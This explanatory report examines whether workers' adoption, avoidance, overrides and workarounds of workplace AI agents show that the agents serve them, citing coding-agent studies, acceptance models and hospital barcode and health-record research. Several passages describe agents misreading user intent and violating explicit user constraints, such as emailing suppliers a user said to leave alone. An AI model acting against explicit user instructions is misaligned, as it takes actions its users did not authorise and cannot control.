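# Whether worker adoption and avoidance show that a workplace AI agent serves its users

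## What adoption and avoidance records measure

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for a person, using tools such as a command line, a browser or company software. According to *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), agents differ from chatbots in that the user hands over some of the initiative, the system acts in a software environment as well as producing text, it works through several steps, and the user has to supervise and correct it along the way. Employers that deploy agents usually keep records of who uses them. Microsoft's *Learning Agent Reports*, for example, describes a dashboard on which executives can track active users, returning users, agent responses and adoption by organisation or role. Managers often infer from such figures that an agent serves its users if people use it, and that something is wrong with it if they avoid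 it. Whether either inference holds depends on what the figures measure.

In an invented example, a company gives its accounts department an agent that reads supplier invoices, matches them to purchase orders, drafts the payment entries and emails suppliers about discrepancies. After a month, the log covers four clerks. Ruth used the agent every working day. Tomasz used it three times in the first week and then stopped. Ines ran every batch through it and then replaced most of its entries with her own. Graham never opened it.

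These records have several possible explanations besides the obvious one, that one user is satisfied and three are unhappy. Ruth may use the agent daily because her manager checks who does, or because she hasn't noticed that it books freight to the wrong account. Tomasz may have found that it kept emailing suppliers he wanted left alone, or he may have moved to payroll in the second week. Ines may be fixing errors, or she may be retyping correct entries because she won't sign for something she didn't write.

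Graham has not used the agent, so he cannot judge it from experience. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* uses a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees to report why people like him stay away. Among non-users whose employers made AI available, 46 percent preferred to keep working as they did, 43 percent cited privacy, security or compliance, 43 percent had ethical objections, and 39 percent did not believe AI could help with their work. Only the last reason is a judgement about usefulness, and a person can hold that belief without having tried AI. Other sceptics have tried it, including a lawyer in Fortune (2026) who used AI for legal research and found it prone to making things up, even in tools built for legal work. If she gave up on such a tool, a monthly count of inactive users would not distinguish her from Graham.

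### What the logs capture and what they miss

*Initial use* is a worker's first use of a tool. Logs record it well if the employer also has a list of everyone who could have used the tool. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, had such a list of Microsoft's engineers for the company's rollout of Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. Earlier studies that searched public code for signs of AI had no such list, so their "non-adopters" could include people who used AI and left no sign of it.

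*Retention* is continued use after the first trial, and it needs a stated threshold. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted an engineer as retained after activity on at least 5 of the 14 days beginning with first use. Microsoft's Copilot dashboard sets a much lower threshold. It counts anyone who performed one intentional action in the past 28 days as an active user, and anyone with at least one action in both the current and previous periods as a returning user. Tomasz fails the 5-of-14 test, but the dashboard would still count him as an active user three weeks after he gave up.

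The factors that predict whether someone tries a tool differ from those that predict whether they keep using it. Engineers who had used Copilot inside their code editor on 60 days or more of the preceding 13 weeks had 83 percent higher odds of trying the command-line version than engineers who had never used the editor version. But engineers who had used the editor version at all had 12 to 15 percent lower odds of continuing with the command-line version. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that these engineers had a familiar tool to return to. If so, those who stopped did so at least as much because of the alternative as because of the agent.

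*Abandonment* means trying a tool and then ceasing to use it, or leaving a task begun with it. In a log it appears as a lack of activity, which could also result from a holiday, a new job or a lost licence. Murphy-Hill and colleagues ended their observation period on 29 April 2026 because Microsoft announced shortly afterwards that most engineers would lose their licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Usage would then have fallen because of company policy, whatever the engineers preferred.

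Abandoned tasks can also be missing from the data altogether. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and a language model rated the sessions' success at 73.2 out of 100 on average. The paper calculates that if developers had abandoned 10% of all sessions before the data captured them, and each of those scored zero, the true average would be 65.9. If they had abandoned 30%, it would be 51.2.

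An *override* is a logged decision to dismiss or reverse what a system recommends or does. Logs count overrides precisely but usually omit the reasons. For example, a sample record in Anthropic's *Claude Code Analytics API* lists 45 accepted and 5 rejected edits for one developer on one day, but no reasons. Accepted code may also be removed later, and the count of accepted lines on Anthropic's dashboard ignores these deletions. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues gathered, only 59.4 percent of agent-produced code survived into commits (saved changes to a project), mainly because the human decided not to keep the rest. The share was 65.0 percent where the agent wrote practically all the committed code. The higher share could reflect better output or less checking, and the researchers do not claim to know which.

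Interruptions are also hard to interpret. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users of Claude Code approve its actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. They seem to have changed how they supervise the agent, which does not necessarily mean they like it less.

Logs are weakest at recording *workarounds*, which are ways of getting the work done that depart from the system's intended procedure. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and counted only breakdowns in which the developer visibly pushed back. Developers who quietly repaired the output left nothing in the chat to count. Such a count is more likely to miss small bugs, because people tend to fix those themselves and to object when an agent oversteps or breaks a rule.

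On many dashboards, Ines would look the same as Ruth. Microsoft's figure for actions per user covers the worker's prompts but not what the worker does with the results. For a developer with Ines's habits, two figures on Anthropic's dashboard would diverge. Code that the developer rewrites by more than 20 percent no longer counts as the agent's contribution, but the lines the developer first accepted still count as accepted lines.

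### What "serving users" can mean

Suppose the log were complete. A manager would still have to decide what the agent is supposed to be doing for Ruth.

The narrowest answer is that the agent should follow *user intent*, meaning what the worker wants from the task. Ruth, for example, wants this batch matched and posted correctly. Tang and colleagues kept to this sense, examining developers' instructions and intentions but not their interests and values, because they thought chat logs could not reliably support claims about the latter.

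Ruth also has considered interests, meaning what she would want on reflection and over the longer term. Suppose the agent posts every entry correctly, but after a year she can no longer spot a forged invoice unaided. The agent may have left her worse off even though it did what she asked each day.

The employer also has a purpose, and may have bought the agent to pay suppliers on time or to run the department with three clerks. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management for *From Tool to Agent*. They point out that the person using a workplace AI system may not be the one who chose how much autonomy it has, benefits from it or bears formal responsibility for the results. The bank staff they interviewed worked with underwriting software that approved or refused loans, and had to explain its decisions to customers. Daily use in a job like that shows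 that the bank runs its lending through the software, but it is poor evidence that the software does what the staff want.

Output figures also mostly measure how well an agent serves the employer. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimated that engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes) than they would have otherwise, but they caution that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. Even if that value rose by a quarter, the change could leave the engineers better or worse off.

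### Misalignment and the other reasons for disappointment

Some workers do avoid an agent because it let them down, but it matters whether the agent was misaligned or incompetent. *Misalignment with user intent* means that the agent pursues or produces something other than what the worker wanted. In one case that Tang and colleagues describe, a developer asked for pagination, meaning pages with explicit navigation, and the agent took this to mean infinite scroll. An incompetent agent pursues the right goal but fails to achieve it. A rough test is whether more skill at the same goal would fix the problem.

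Tang and colleagues classed 26.95 percent of 16,118 breakdowns as misread intent, 17.82 percent as faulty implementation of the right task, and 38.33 percent, the largest group, as violations of an explicit constraint. A breakdown could have more than one label, and they call all of these misalignment, using the word more broadly than this report does. Constraint violations are hard to classify. An agent that emails a supplier after Tomasz told it not to has done something he did not want, but it may have done so because it lost track of the instruction.

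The causes of breakdowns are even harder to identify. The language model that labelled the breakdowns worked from the conversations, which contain much more information than a usage log, but it could not determine a cause in 26.85 percent of the breakdowns and in about half of the faulty implementations. On a test sample, its labels for cause matched those of human experts 72 percent of the time.

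A capable, well-directed agent can still fit badly with the way people work. Shome and colleagues had 31 people try two commercial agents on simple tasks. Most succeeded, but participants struggled with the agents' excessive messages and inability to adapt to different styles of collaboration. In the Gallup survey, 88 percent of those who strongly agreed that AI integrated well with their systems and processes used it frequently, compared with 55 percent of the rest. Good integration may encourage use, but people who use AI every day may also come to think that it fits.

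Workers may also avoid an agent because using it takes too much attention, time or money. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites earlier research which found that radiologists disengage from AI input when reconciling it with their own reading takes too much effort. The same paper suggests that falling engagement among experienced users may mean that a system advises too often, which can happen even when the advice is good.

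### How much a record can reveal

*Validity* is the degree to which a measure supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same number can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. A count of active users is a reasonable guide to how many licences to renew, but it may be a very poor guide to whether the agent follows its users' intent. Microsoft similarly warns that the same Copilot metric might rise or fall with use of the product, and that organisations should look at each team's circumstances.

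The *likelihood ratio* puts this more exactly. It compares how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

likelihood ratio = P(avoidance given a misaligned agent) / P(avoidance given an aligned agent)

When a worker avoids the agent, the odds that it is misaligned should be multiplied by this ratio. The further the ratio is above 1, the stronger the evidence of misalignment. If four clerks in ten would drop the invoice agent whether or not it did what they wanted, the ratio is 1, and a manager who hears that Tomasz dropped it has learned nothing about its alignment.

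The denominator covers every agent that understands its users well but is slow, error-prone, awkward to fit into their work, or unwelcome for unrelated reasons. The more often workers avoid such agents, the closer the ratio comes to 1. The same arithmetic applies to adoption. Where a manager insists on daily use, workers will use aligned and misaligned agents alike, so Ruth's unbroken month of use is weak evidence for either.

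### Exit, voice and the workaround

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people who are unhappy with a firm or an organisation can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Exit signals dissatisfaction but not the reason for it, which voice provides. Hirschman contrasted voice with "a private, 'secret' vote in the anonymity of a supermarket", in a passage that First Things' *Exit and Voice* quotes. Usage counts record this kind of private vote. Anthropic's documentation tells administrators to look for dips in usage that "may indicate friction or issues", but administrators can learn little more than that from exit alone. Transcripts are more informative because they contain the corrections that Tang and colleagues counted. These corrections are a form of voice, though workers direct them at the agent and not at whoever bought it.

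Hirschman recalled in a later essay that he had thought exit generally required no sacrifice, except where loyalty was present, while voice typically took time and effort. At work, both can be hard or risky. A clerk whose manager expects everyone to use the agent cannot simply drop it, and complaining about a tool that the finance director chose is risky. A worker who will do neither can still work around the agent. Ines stays on the list of active users, raises no objection and gets the entries the way she wants them.

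Researchers in different fields have interpreted records like these in four ways. Studies of technology use support the view that workers find a tool useful if they keep using it when they are free to stop. Economists call this way of inferring preferences from choices "revealed preference". Studies of hospital software suggest that workarounds and abandonment show where a system fails the people who have to use it. Research on automation suggests that people use systems they trust and avoid those they distrust, so they can rely too much on a poor system (misuse) and neglect a good one (disuse). Work on recommender systems, which choose what to show people partly based on what they clicked before, suggests that people can use a product heavily and still not get what they want from it.

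## The case that voluntary use shows an agent is useful

Suppose the finance director lets the four clerks choose whether to use the invoice agent, and nobody checks who opens it. After six months, Ruth still uses it every day, even though she could go back to typing entries on the old screen. Someone who trusts adoption figures would argue that Ruth is a better judge of the agent than any outside evaluator, because she knows which suppliers send messy invoices and what a correct posting looks like. She is also the one who loses time if the agent works badly.

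The argument is strong because a benchmark tests only tasks that somebody else picked, and a survey covers only the questions its designers thought of. Ruth's choice to use the agent reflects everything about it that she cares about, including how tedious its work is to check and other things she might struggle to put into words. Enthusiasm for a new tool could explain why she used it in the first week, but is unlikely to explain why she still uses it in the sixth month.

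### What the argument assumes

Applied to Ruth, the revealed-preference argument starts from the assumption that she will keep using the agent only while

value of the work with the agent − her effort in using it > value of the work by hand − her effort in doing it

A worker's effort with an agent includes prompting it, waiting for it, and checking and repairing its output. If she keeps using the agent when she could stop, an observer can infer that she is better off using it than working without it, and doesn't need to measure the benefits or effort of either option.

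Voluntary use suggests only that an agent is more useful than the alternative, so workers may choose a mediocre agent over a dreadful entry screen. They may also choose an agent that is misaligned in one respect. Ruth may put up with its emails to suppliers she wanted left alone because the invoice matching saves her two hours. Continued voluntary use is therefore better evidence that an agent is useful on balance than that it follows user intent.

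Ruth also needs a real alternative. If the company has retired the old entry screen, or her manager will think less of her for using it, her daily use is weak evidence about the agent. She also has to know the results of her choice. If she hasn't noticed the misposted freight, it can't affect her decision to use the agent. Developers in a trial by the research organisation METR took 19 percent longer with AI, though they estimated that it had made them faster. Finally, her aims have to be stable enough that she would make the same choice on reflection as on a rushed afternoon, which may not be true of people with inconsistent preferences.

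Defenders of the argument can accept all this and still argue that work meets these conditions better than most of life does. Ruth does the same task hundreds of times, and suppliers who haven't been paid will call. In a company with two hundred clerks, individual misjudgements will partly cancel out, but shared ones won't, and an error that looks plausible in every freight posting could easily mislead all the clerks.

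Continued use is stronger evidence that an agent is useful when workers are free to stop. Suppose that, among clerks who are free to stop, 70 percent would keep using a useful agent and 20 percent would keep using a useless one. One clerk's continued use then has a likelihood ratio of 3.5, which would take a manager from even odds to 78 percent confidence that the agent is useful. If clerks were ordered to use the agent, perhaps 95 percent would keep using a useful one and 90 percent a useless one. The ratio would drop to about 1.06, and the manager would end up at 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but the ratio would also drop with any realistic ones.

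### Use and success in information-systems research

Researchers who study workplace computing have argued about this inference for decades. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, related people's use of a system to how much they believed it would improve their job performance (perceived usefulness) and how free of effort they believed using it would be (perceived ease of use). Perceived usefulness correlated more strongly with use in both of Davis's studies. Perceived ease of use had a correlation of 0.45 with current use in one study and 0.59 with future use in the other, and it may have affected use mainly by making a system seem more useful.

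Beliefs about usefulness and ease of use became the core of the technology acceptance model, in which beliefs shape intentions and intentions shape use. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw tested the model in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989). At the end of 14 weeks, perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions, and intentions correlated with use at 0.63. Ease of use had a small effect that faded with time. People's sense of what others expected of them ("subjective norms") had no effect on intentions.

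These results favor trusting adoption figures, but the model predicts use from workers' beliefs about a system, while a manager with a dashboard has to infer those beliefs from use. That inference is safe only if little else makes people use the system. Even then, it shows only that workers believe the agent is useful, since a clerk who wrongly thinks an agent improves her work will use it just as the model predicts. Early tests also relied on people's reports of their own use, a weakness that *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* addressed by measuring actual use of an email system.

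In *The DeLone and McLean Model of Information Systems Success*, DeLone and McLean (2003) updated their 1992 model, which describes success rather than acceptance, the subject of Davis's model. The updated version counts use (or the intention to use) as one of six dimensions of success, along with system quality, information quality, service quality, user satisfaction and net benefits. DeLone and McLean had already specified in 1992 that use is a relevant measure only when it is voluntary.

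Critics thought the condition took away much of the measure's value. If everyone has to use a payroll system, use is 100 percent whether the system is good or bad. Non-use is also ambiguous, because people may have more urgent things to do. Some critics concluded that researchers had been trying to measure usefulness, and that use was a good proxy for it only where people had a choice.

Seddon also argued in *A Respecification and Extension of the DeLone and McLean Model* (1997) that the model was confusing because it mixed two kinds of explanation. A process explanation describes a sequence of events, in which a company installs a system, people use it and effects follow. A variance explanation relates quantities, so that more use goes with more benefit. A clerk has to use an agent to benefit from it directly, but using it twice as much doesn't necessarily double the benefit. For example,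 an agent that needs five prompts per invoice will generate more activity than one that needs a single prompt.

The evidence from compulsory systems supports the critics. In a field test of DeLone and McLean's model on a mandatory system, user satisfaction strongly predicted the system's impact on individuals, but the amount of use had no significant influence. Use of many workplace agents is only partly voluntary, and the evidence for such settings is less decisive. *Assessing the Validity of IS Success Models* compared DeLone and McLean's model with Seddon's among 274 users of a university's student information system, in what it calls a "quasi-voluntary" setting. Both models fitted the data reasonably well.

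### Who tried a coding agent at Microsoft, and who kept it

The Microsoft rollout that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied comes closer than most workplaces to the conditions the argument assumes. Engineers could try Copilot CLI or ignore it, and they had already had other versions of Copilot for several years, including one in their code editors. They may not have been entirely free to choose, since the researchers acknowledge that managers who used the tool may also have directed engineers to use it, implicitly or explicitly.

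The research combines two studies, which together cover tens of thousands of engineers. The adoption study covers only Copilot CLI. Some engineers already had Claude Code and so faced a different decision, so the study excludes two large divisions with broad access to that tool, individual licence holders elsewhere and people who had lost their licences. It also excludes anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January 2026, the date used as the start of the rollout.

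They then fitted two statistical models. The first estimated, week by week, the odds that an engineer who had never used the tool would try it. The second estimated the odds that an engineer who had tried it would keep using it, defined as being active on at least 5 of the first 14 days. They chose 5 days to approximate use on half of the working days, and they also fitted the second model with thresholds of 3 and 7 days. Both models compared engineers who worked in the same broad division and faced the decision in the same week.

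Colleagues' use of the tool made the largest difference to whether engineers first tried it. The researchers counted how many of an engineer's "skip-level peers", meaning engineers who report up to the same manager's manager, had used the tool in the previous 14 days.

| Compared with engineers for whom the figure was zero | Odds of first use | Odds of retention |
|---|---|---|
| More than a quarter of skip-level peers used the tool | +216% | +66% |
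| Direct manager used the tool | +82% | +22% |
| Two or more pull requests a week before the rollout | +34% | +31% |
| Copilot in the code editor on 60 or more days before the rollout | +83% | −12% to −15% |

These figures compare odds rather than probabilities. If 2 percent of engineers without such peers would try the tool in a given week, odds 216 percent higher would bring the share to about 6 percent. That is still a very large effect for a factor outside the tool itself. A count of first uses therefore largely measures how a tool spreads through an organisation. Retention is better evidence of usefulness, because by then the engineers have tried the tool and peers matter much less, though the remaining 66 percent difference in odds is too large to ignore.

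The peer effect may also be a sign that the tool is useful. Engineers may copy colleagues because they have seen the tool work, in which case its spread reflects its usefulness. Or similar engineers may work near one another and have similar uses for it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cannot separate influence from similarity. Their result need not contradict the 1989 finding about subjective norms, because the two studies measured different things. A colleague can show an engineer what a tool is good for without making them feel obliged to use it.

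The last row of the table covers the engineers who had a familiar tool to go back to. They were less likely to keep using the agent, as revealed preference would lead us to expect of people with a good alternative. When they did keep using it, their choice was stronger evidence that the agent is useful than continued use by engineers who had nothing comparable. Career stage and tenure made little difference to either outcome.

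These figures are also more reliable because the study stopped before most engineers lost Claude Code. Engineers who had to move to Copilot CLI would have looked like willing adopters.

### Whether adopters got more done

Retention would be a poor guide to usefulness if engineers kept using the tools but gained nothing from them. The outcomes study covers both Copilot CLI and Claude Code, and counts pull requests that engineers merged within 28 days of creating them. Its main estimate includes engineers who used either tool in the week of 5 to 11 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout. Engineers in the comparison group also had to have merged at least two pull requests in that period.

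The tools were not randomly assigned, so the study had to estimate what the adopters would have done without them. It divided a sample of engineers who never used either tool into ten groups, and used 461 days of earlier data to model how the adopters' output moved with that of the groups. The model then predicted the adopters' output for the next 115 days. The adopters merged 24.0 percent more than predicted. The 95 percent credible interval was 14.5 to 33.7 percent, meaning that, under the model, there is a 95 percent probability that the true gain lies in that range.

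The comparison removes the effects of holidays and company-wide deadlines, which affect both groups, but not those of a product launch that kept only the adopters busy. As a placebo check, the analysis was rerun as if the tools had arrived on 6 October 2025, when any apparent gain must have had another cause. The estimate was −1.1 percent, with an interval from −10.6 to 8.6. This makes a persistent flaw in the comparison less likely, though it can't rule out some other change that affected the adopters in January. Novelty doesn't explain the gain well either. The gain was 29.4 percent in February and 20.0 percent across March and April, a difference within the range of chance.

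A separate analysis compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15.0 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used a tool on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1 percent more in weeks with five or more days of use. Fixed differences between engineers in skill or role can't explain this pattern, but changes in their work from week to week can. For example, an engineer with a week of small fixes may both use the agent more often and merge more pull requests. The analysis therefore reports an association, not proof of cause.

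Neither analysis fully supports treating retention as evidence that a tool is useful. The 24 percent estimate covers everyone who used a tool in one January week, including any who soon stopped using it, so it can't show whether the engineers who continued were the ones who benefited.

The comparison between the tools is also awkward for the argument. Engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 24.9 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used it, and those who used only Claude Code merged 11.4 percent more. Yet public comparisons in early 2026 generally rated Claude Code the better tool for autonomous work. Perhaps developers' preferences don't closely track merged pull requests. The paper suggests that engineers may have used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI may fit Microsoft's way of working better.

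The researchers have a conflict of interest because they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI. They disclose this, report no explicit pressure, and accept that their position may have shaped the research. Still, a finding that the company's own product outperformed a competitor's calls for more caution than the other findings. The enthusiastic comments they quote also call for more caution, because they came from a survey of people who had attended an internal event about these tools.

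### Whether merged code is worth having

Amazon has stated that its usage metrics correlate with outputs, and the Microsoft results also suggest a link. The obvious objection is that merged code isn't necessarily valuable. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined how much of the extra code reaches a finished product. The study used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the code-hosting platform. It matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI in ways the data didn't capture.

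The full set of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised developers' commits by 180 percent. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50 percent, and releases by only 30 percent. To check whether people simply adopt tools at busy times, the study also examined developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan without AI features. Their activity jumped and then returned to normal, whereas the gains from AI tools lasted through the 30 weeks of observation.

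The paper attributes the falling percentages to human work that AI hasn't sped up as much, such as reviewing code and managing releases. In its model, each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and neither is a good substitute for the other. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only about 59 percent if human effort stayed the same. The paper acknowledges that the model is highly stylised, but it explains how developers can experience a dramatic improvement in their own work that customers barely notice.

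Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large software marketplaces and found a broad increase in new applications since mid-2025, though not on all four. Total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen on any of them. The extra applications may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies write for internal use, which matters for judging workplace agents.

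Volume can also mislead at the level of the individual developer. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two years of code-editor logs from 400 AI users and 400 non-users. The AI users produced substantially more code and deleted significantly more. In a survey for the same study, 62 professionals who used AI reported higher productivity but little change in how they edited code. The survey and the logs measured different things, so the contrast is only weak evidence that users overlook the extra rework.

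Ruth's choice to use the agent can still be evidence that it benefits her. A developer whose dull work now takes half as long has gained something even if the product ships on the same day. Workers' continued use is weaker evidence that the agent is valuable to their employer, because workers can reasonably keep using a tool that benefits only them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer through AI. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's main estimate of AI's contribution, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is lower, at 1.46 times the earlier output. Only about 12 percent came when a developer started using AI, and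 the rest was associated with accumulated use. This suggests that continued use is a better sign of benefit than first use, though productive developers may accumulate use faster.

Because the company had made the number of pull requests its target, He and colleagues looked for signs that developers were gaming the count. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk the typical pull request, but its size grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests, and the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. The researchers take these checks as evidence against gaming, but say the checks "do not show the value of the added code".

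Some of the downsides fell on people other than the developers who chose to use AI. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. A developer can decide to keep using an agent without considering any of this, just as Ruth can without considering a colleague who has to reconcile the freight postings at the end of the quarter.

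The company also paid for the tools and set no limits on licences or tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge). Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Because the developers did not pay for the agent themselves, their continued use shows that it is worth their time and effort, but not that it is worth $856 a month.

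## The case that workarounds and abandonment show where a system fails its users

Ruth's continued use suggests that the invoice agent is worth her trouble on balance, but it doesn't show the finance director what to fix. Someone who studies workarounds would learn more from the entries that Ines replaces. If she retypes only those for invoices with a freight charge, the agent probably handles freight badly, and anyone who sat beside her for a morning could discover this. If she retypes every entry, even the correct ones, the problem more likely lies in who is held responsible for the postings.

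The argument is that workarounds take effort, and people seldom make that effort without a reason. Designers build a procedure around their own understanding of the work. If that understanding is wrong, workers who still have to get the job done will find another way, so the point where they leave the procedure is a good place to look for the fault. Abandonment can also indicate a fault, but it gives less information about where the fault is. Ines's corrections point to particular entries, whereas the only record Tomasz left is the date he stopped.

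Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where staff can't put off giving a drug until somebody repairs the software.

### Barcodes on the medicine cart

*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studies a technology meant to stop nurses giving the wrong drug. The nurse scans a barcode on the medication and another on the patient's wristband. A computer compares them with the order and raises an alarm if the patient, drug, dose, route or time is wrong. The nurse can then change course, or override the alarm and give a reason.

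The researchers combined five methods between 2003 and 2006 because they expected each one alone to miss things. They observed nurses giving medication at two hospitals, through 62 structured observations and by shadowing 31 nurses. They interviewed 29 nurses, along with pharmacists, IT staff and managers. They sat in on hospital meetings about the system. At one hospital, a team of staff and engineers carried out a failure modes and effects analysis, a step-by-step review of how a process could go wrong, with the causes and effects of each failure. The team listed 202 possible failures, 92 of them related to the barcode system. The researchers also analysed a month of override logs from four hospitals, covering more than 300,000 administrations of medication.

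Koppel and colleagues found 15 types of workaround. In seven, staff left out a step, such as scanning the patient. In one, nurses recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it. In the other seven, staff changed a step or added an unauthorised one. For example, some nurses muted the alarms to avoid disturbing patients, and some scanned one packet several times when the dose came in several packets. They traced these workarounds to 31 probable causes.

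| Kind of cause | Number of causes | Types of workaround they contributed to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | 15 | The scanner's battery dies |
| Organisation | 12 | 15 | The pharmacy sends tablets of the wrong strength |
| Task | 3 | 14 | Scanning is slower than other methods |
| Patient | 2 | 7 | The patient is asleep or agitated |
| Environment | 3 | 7 | The drug is in a refrigerator far from the scanner |

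Only about a third of the causes of the workarounds were technological, and slightly more came from how the hospitals organised the work. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because someone had covered them with a label reminding staff to scan. Not all of the technological causes were bad design, either. One was a false sense of security, where staff worked around the procedure by skipping their own visual checks because they trusted the scanner too much to catch mistakes.

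One of the 15 workarounds shows how a small obstacle can endanger patients. A computer cart may be too big for the patient's room, or may have to stay plugged in in the corridor. To save time going between cart and bed on every round, a nurse sticks a second copy of the patient's barcode to the cart. Other nurses put copies on doorjambs and clipboards, or wore several on a sleeve. On the next round, the nurse scans the drug and then the copy, and the computer accepts the scan because the drug matches that patient's order. But nobody has checked who is in the bed, so the computer can't warn the nurse if it's the wrong patient.

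If a manager banned the stickers, the cart still wouldn't fit through the door. Koppel and colleagues therefore doubt that repeating the rules or adding more will do much to reduce workarounds. They recommend making it easier to follow the policy than to get around it.

The stickers also show that override logs can miss workarounds. Nurses overrode the system for 10.3 percent of medications and 4.2 percent of patients, but a nurse who scans a sticker doesn't need to override anything. The researchers list the override logs as a source for only three of the 15 types of workaround. They found the others by watching, asking and going through the process with the people who used it.

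Even where the logs contain reasons, the reasons may not identify a fault. In about 60 percent of the patient overrides, the wristband barcode was missing or unreadable, a problem a hospital can act on. But in more than three-quarters of the medication overrides, nurses reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan, and didn't specify whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault. Koppel and colleagues also warn that these are staff explanations of overrides, and don't measure how often each workaround or cause occurs.

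The number of possible causes makes diagnosis harder still. Of the 31 causes, 19 could lead a nurse to give a drug without scanning it. A workaround therefore narrows down where in the process to look, but someone still has to find out why the nurse didn't follow the procedure.

These hospitals used systems that are now two decades old, and their vendors changed some hardware and software in response to the findings. But according to the review *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, interruptions and poor fit with clinical work can still easily undermine the accuracy that barcodes offer.

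### Paper notes beside the electronic record

Electronic health records give staff more ways to depart from the intended procedure, since they cover nearly everything a clinic does. Jason Saleem and colleagues found 125 uses of paper among 20 healthcare workers at a veterans' hospital in Indianapolis that already had electronic records (Health Imaging, *Study: Paper-based workarounds may improve EMR functionality*). The most common reasons were efficiency and ease of use, then jogging their own memory, then alerting someone to new or important information. The 11 categories listed in *EHR design flaws causing doctors to revert to paper* (2013) also include complicated tasks that the software didn't support, a preference for things they could hold, and a belief that paper provides proof.

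In *Paper- and computer-based workarounds to electronic health record use*, Flanagan, Saleem, Millitello and colleagues (2013) then looked for the same categories in 11 primary care clinics. They observed 120 staff at work and found ten of the 11 categories. The clinics belonged to three organisations, each with a record system of its own design, yet many of the same workarounds appeared at all three. A single badly designed screen is therefore less likely to have been responsible.

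Flanagan and colleagues also added a category called "no correct path", for cases in which the software doesn't offer the option that the user needs. InformationWeek's *Healthcare Workarounds Expose EHR Flaws* describes two such cases. Doctors who told patients to split their blood pressure pills couldn't record the instruction, so the system got the timing of renewals wrong. In the other case, a reminder about colonoscopies kept appearing after staff had scheduled the test, until a nurse silenced it by ticking a box that falsely recorded that the patient had declined. These cases best support the view that workarounds show where a system fails, because the missing option is easy to identify and a programmer could add it.

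Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, tried to find out why people use workarounds. They recorded about 200 hours of work by 47 physicians, nurses and clerks at a Dutch university hospital and interviewed them about what they had done. Of the 15 reasons they identified, only four concerned the technology, while five concerned the people using the system, four the organisation and two the tasks.

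Such shares depend on how researchers sort the causes. Blijleven and colleagues put users' not knowing how to do something in the software under "persons", even though some of those users had received no training or found it too superficial. Koppel and colleagues put inadequate training under "organisation". Both studies also count kinds of reason, so a fault that affects every patient counts the same as one that occurs once a month. The figures make it unsafe to assume that a workaround means bad software, but a hospital can't use them to work out how much of its trouble the software causes.

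Some workarounds have several causes. At one clinic in *Inefficient Processes and Associated Factors in Primary Care Nursing*, staff could use their computers only when these were docked, but clinic policy kept staff moving with the patient, so they wrote on paper between docks. Neither the hardware nor the policy alone would have required paper. *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers, 2022), a review of 62 studies, added seven reasons for workarounds to the earlier 15, including distrust of the new system and wards too busy for anyone to keep the record up to date.

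Some workarounds need no remedy. Clinicians at the Dutch hospital wrote keywords on paper during consultations so that they could look at the patient, and typed them in afterwards. They thought the better contact was worth the extra time. Saleem, who has spent years studying this behaviour, says "My office is littered with paper reminders and Post-it notes". He uses them because he can see a note on his desk without logging in. Flanagan and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to expect electronic records to replace every paper aid of this kind. Similarly, a clerk who keeps a handwritten list of difficult suppliers beside the invoice agent isn't necessarily compensating for a defect in it.

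### Why a failing system can produce a smooth log

Workarounds would be easier to learn from if workers reported them. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (2003), Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson found that nurses usually fixed problems on the spot so they could continue caring for the patient, and seldom reported them to anyone who might have removed the cause. These fixes helped the current patient but left the next nurse to face the same problem.

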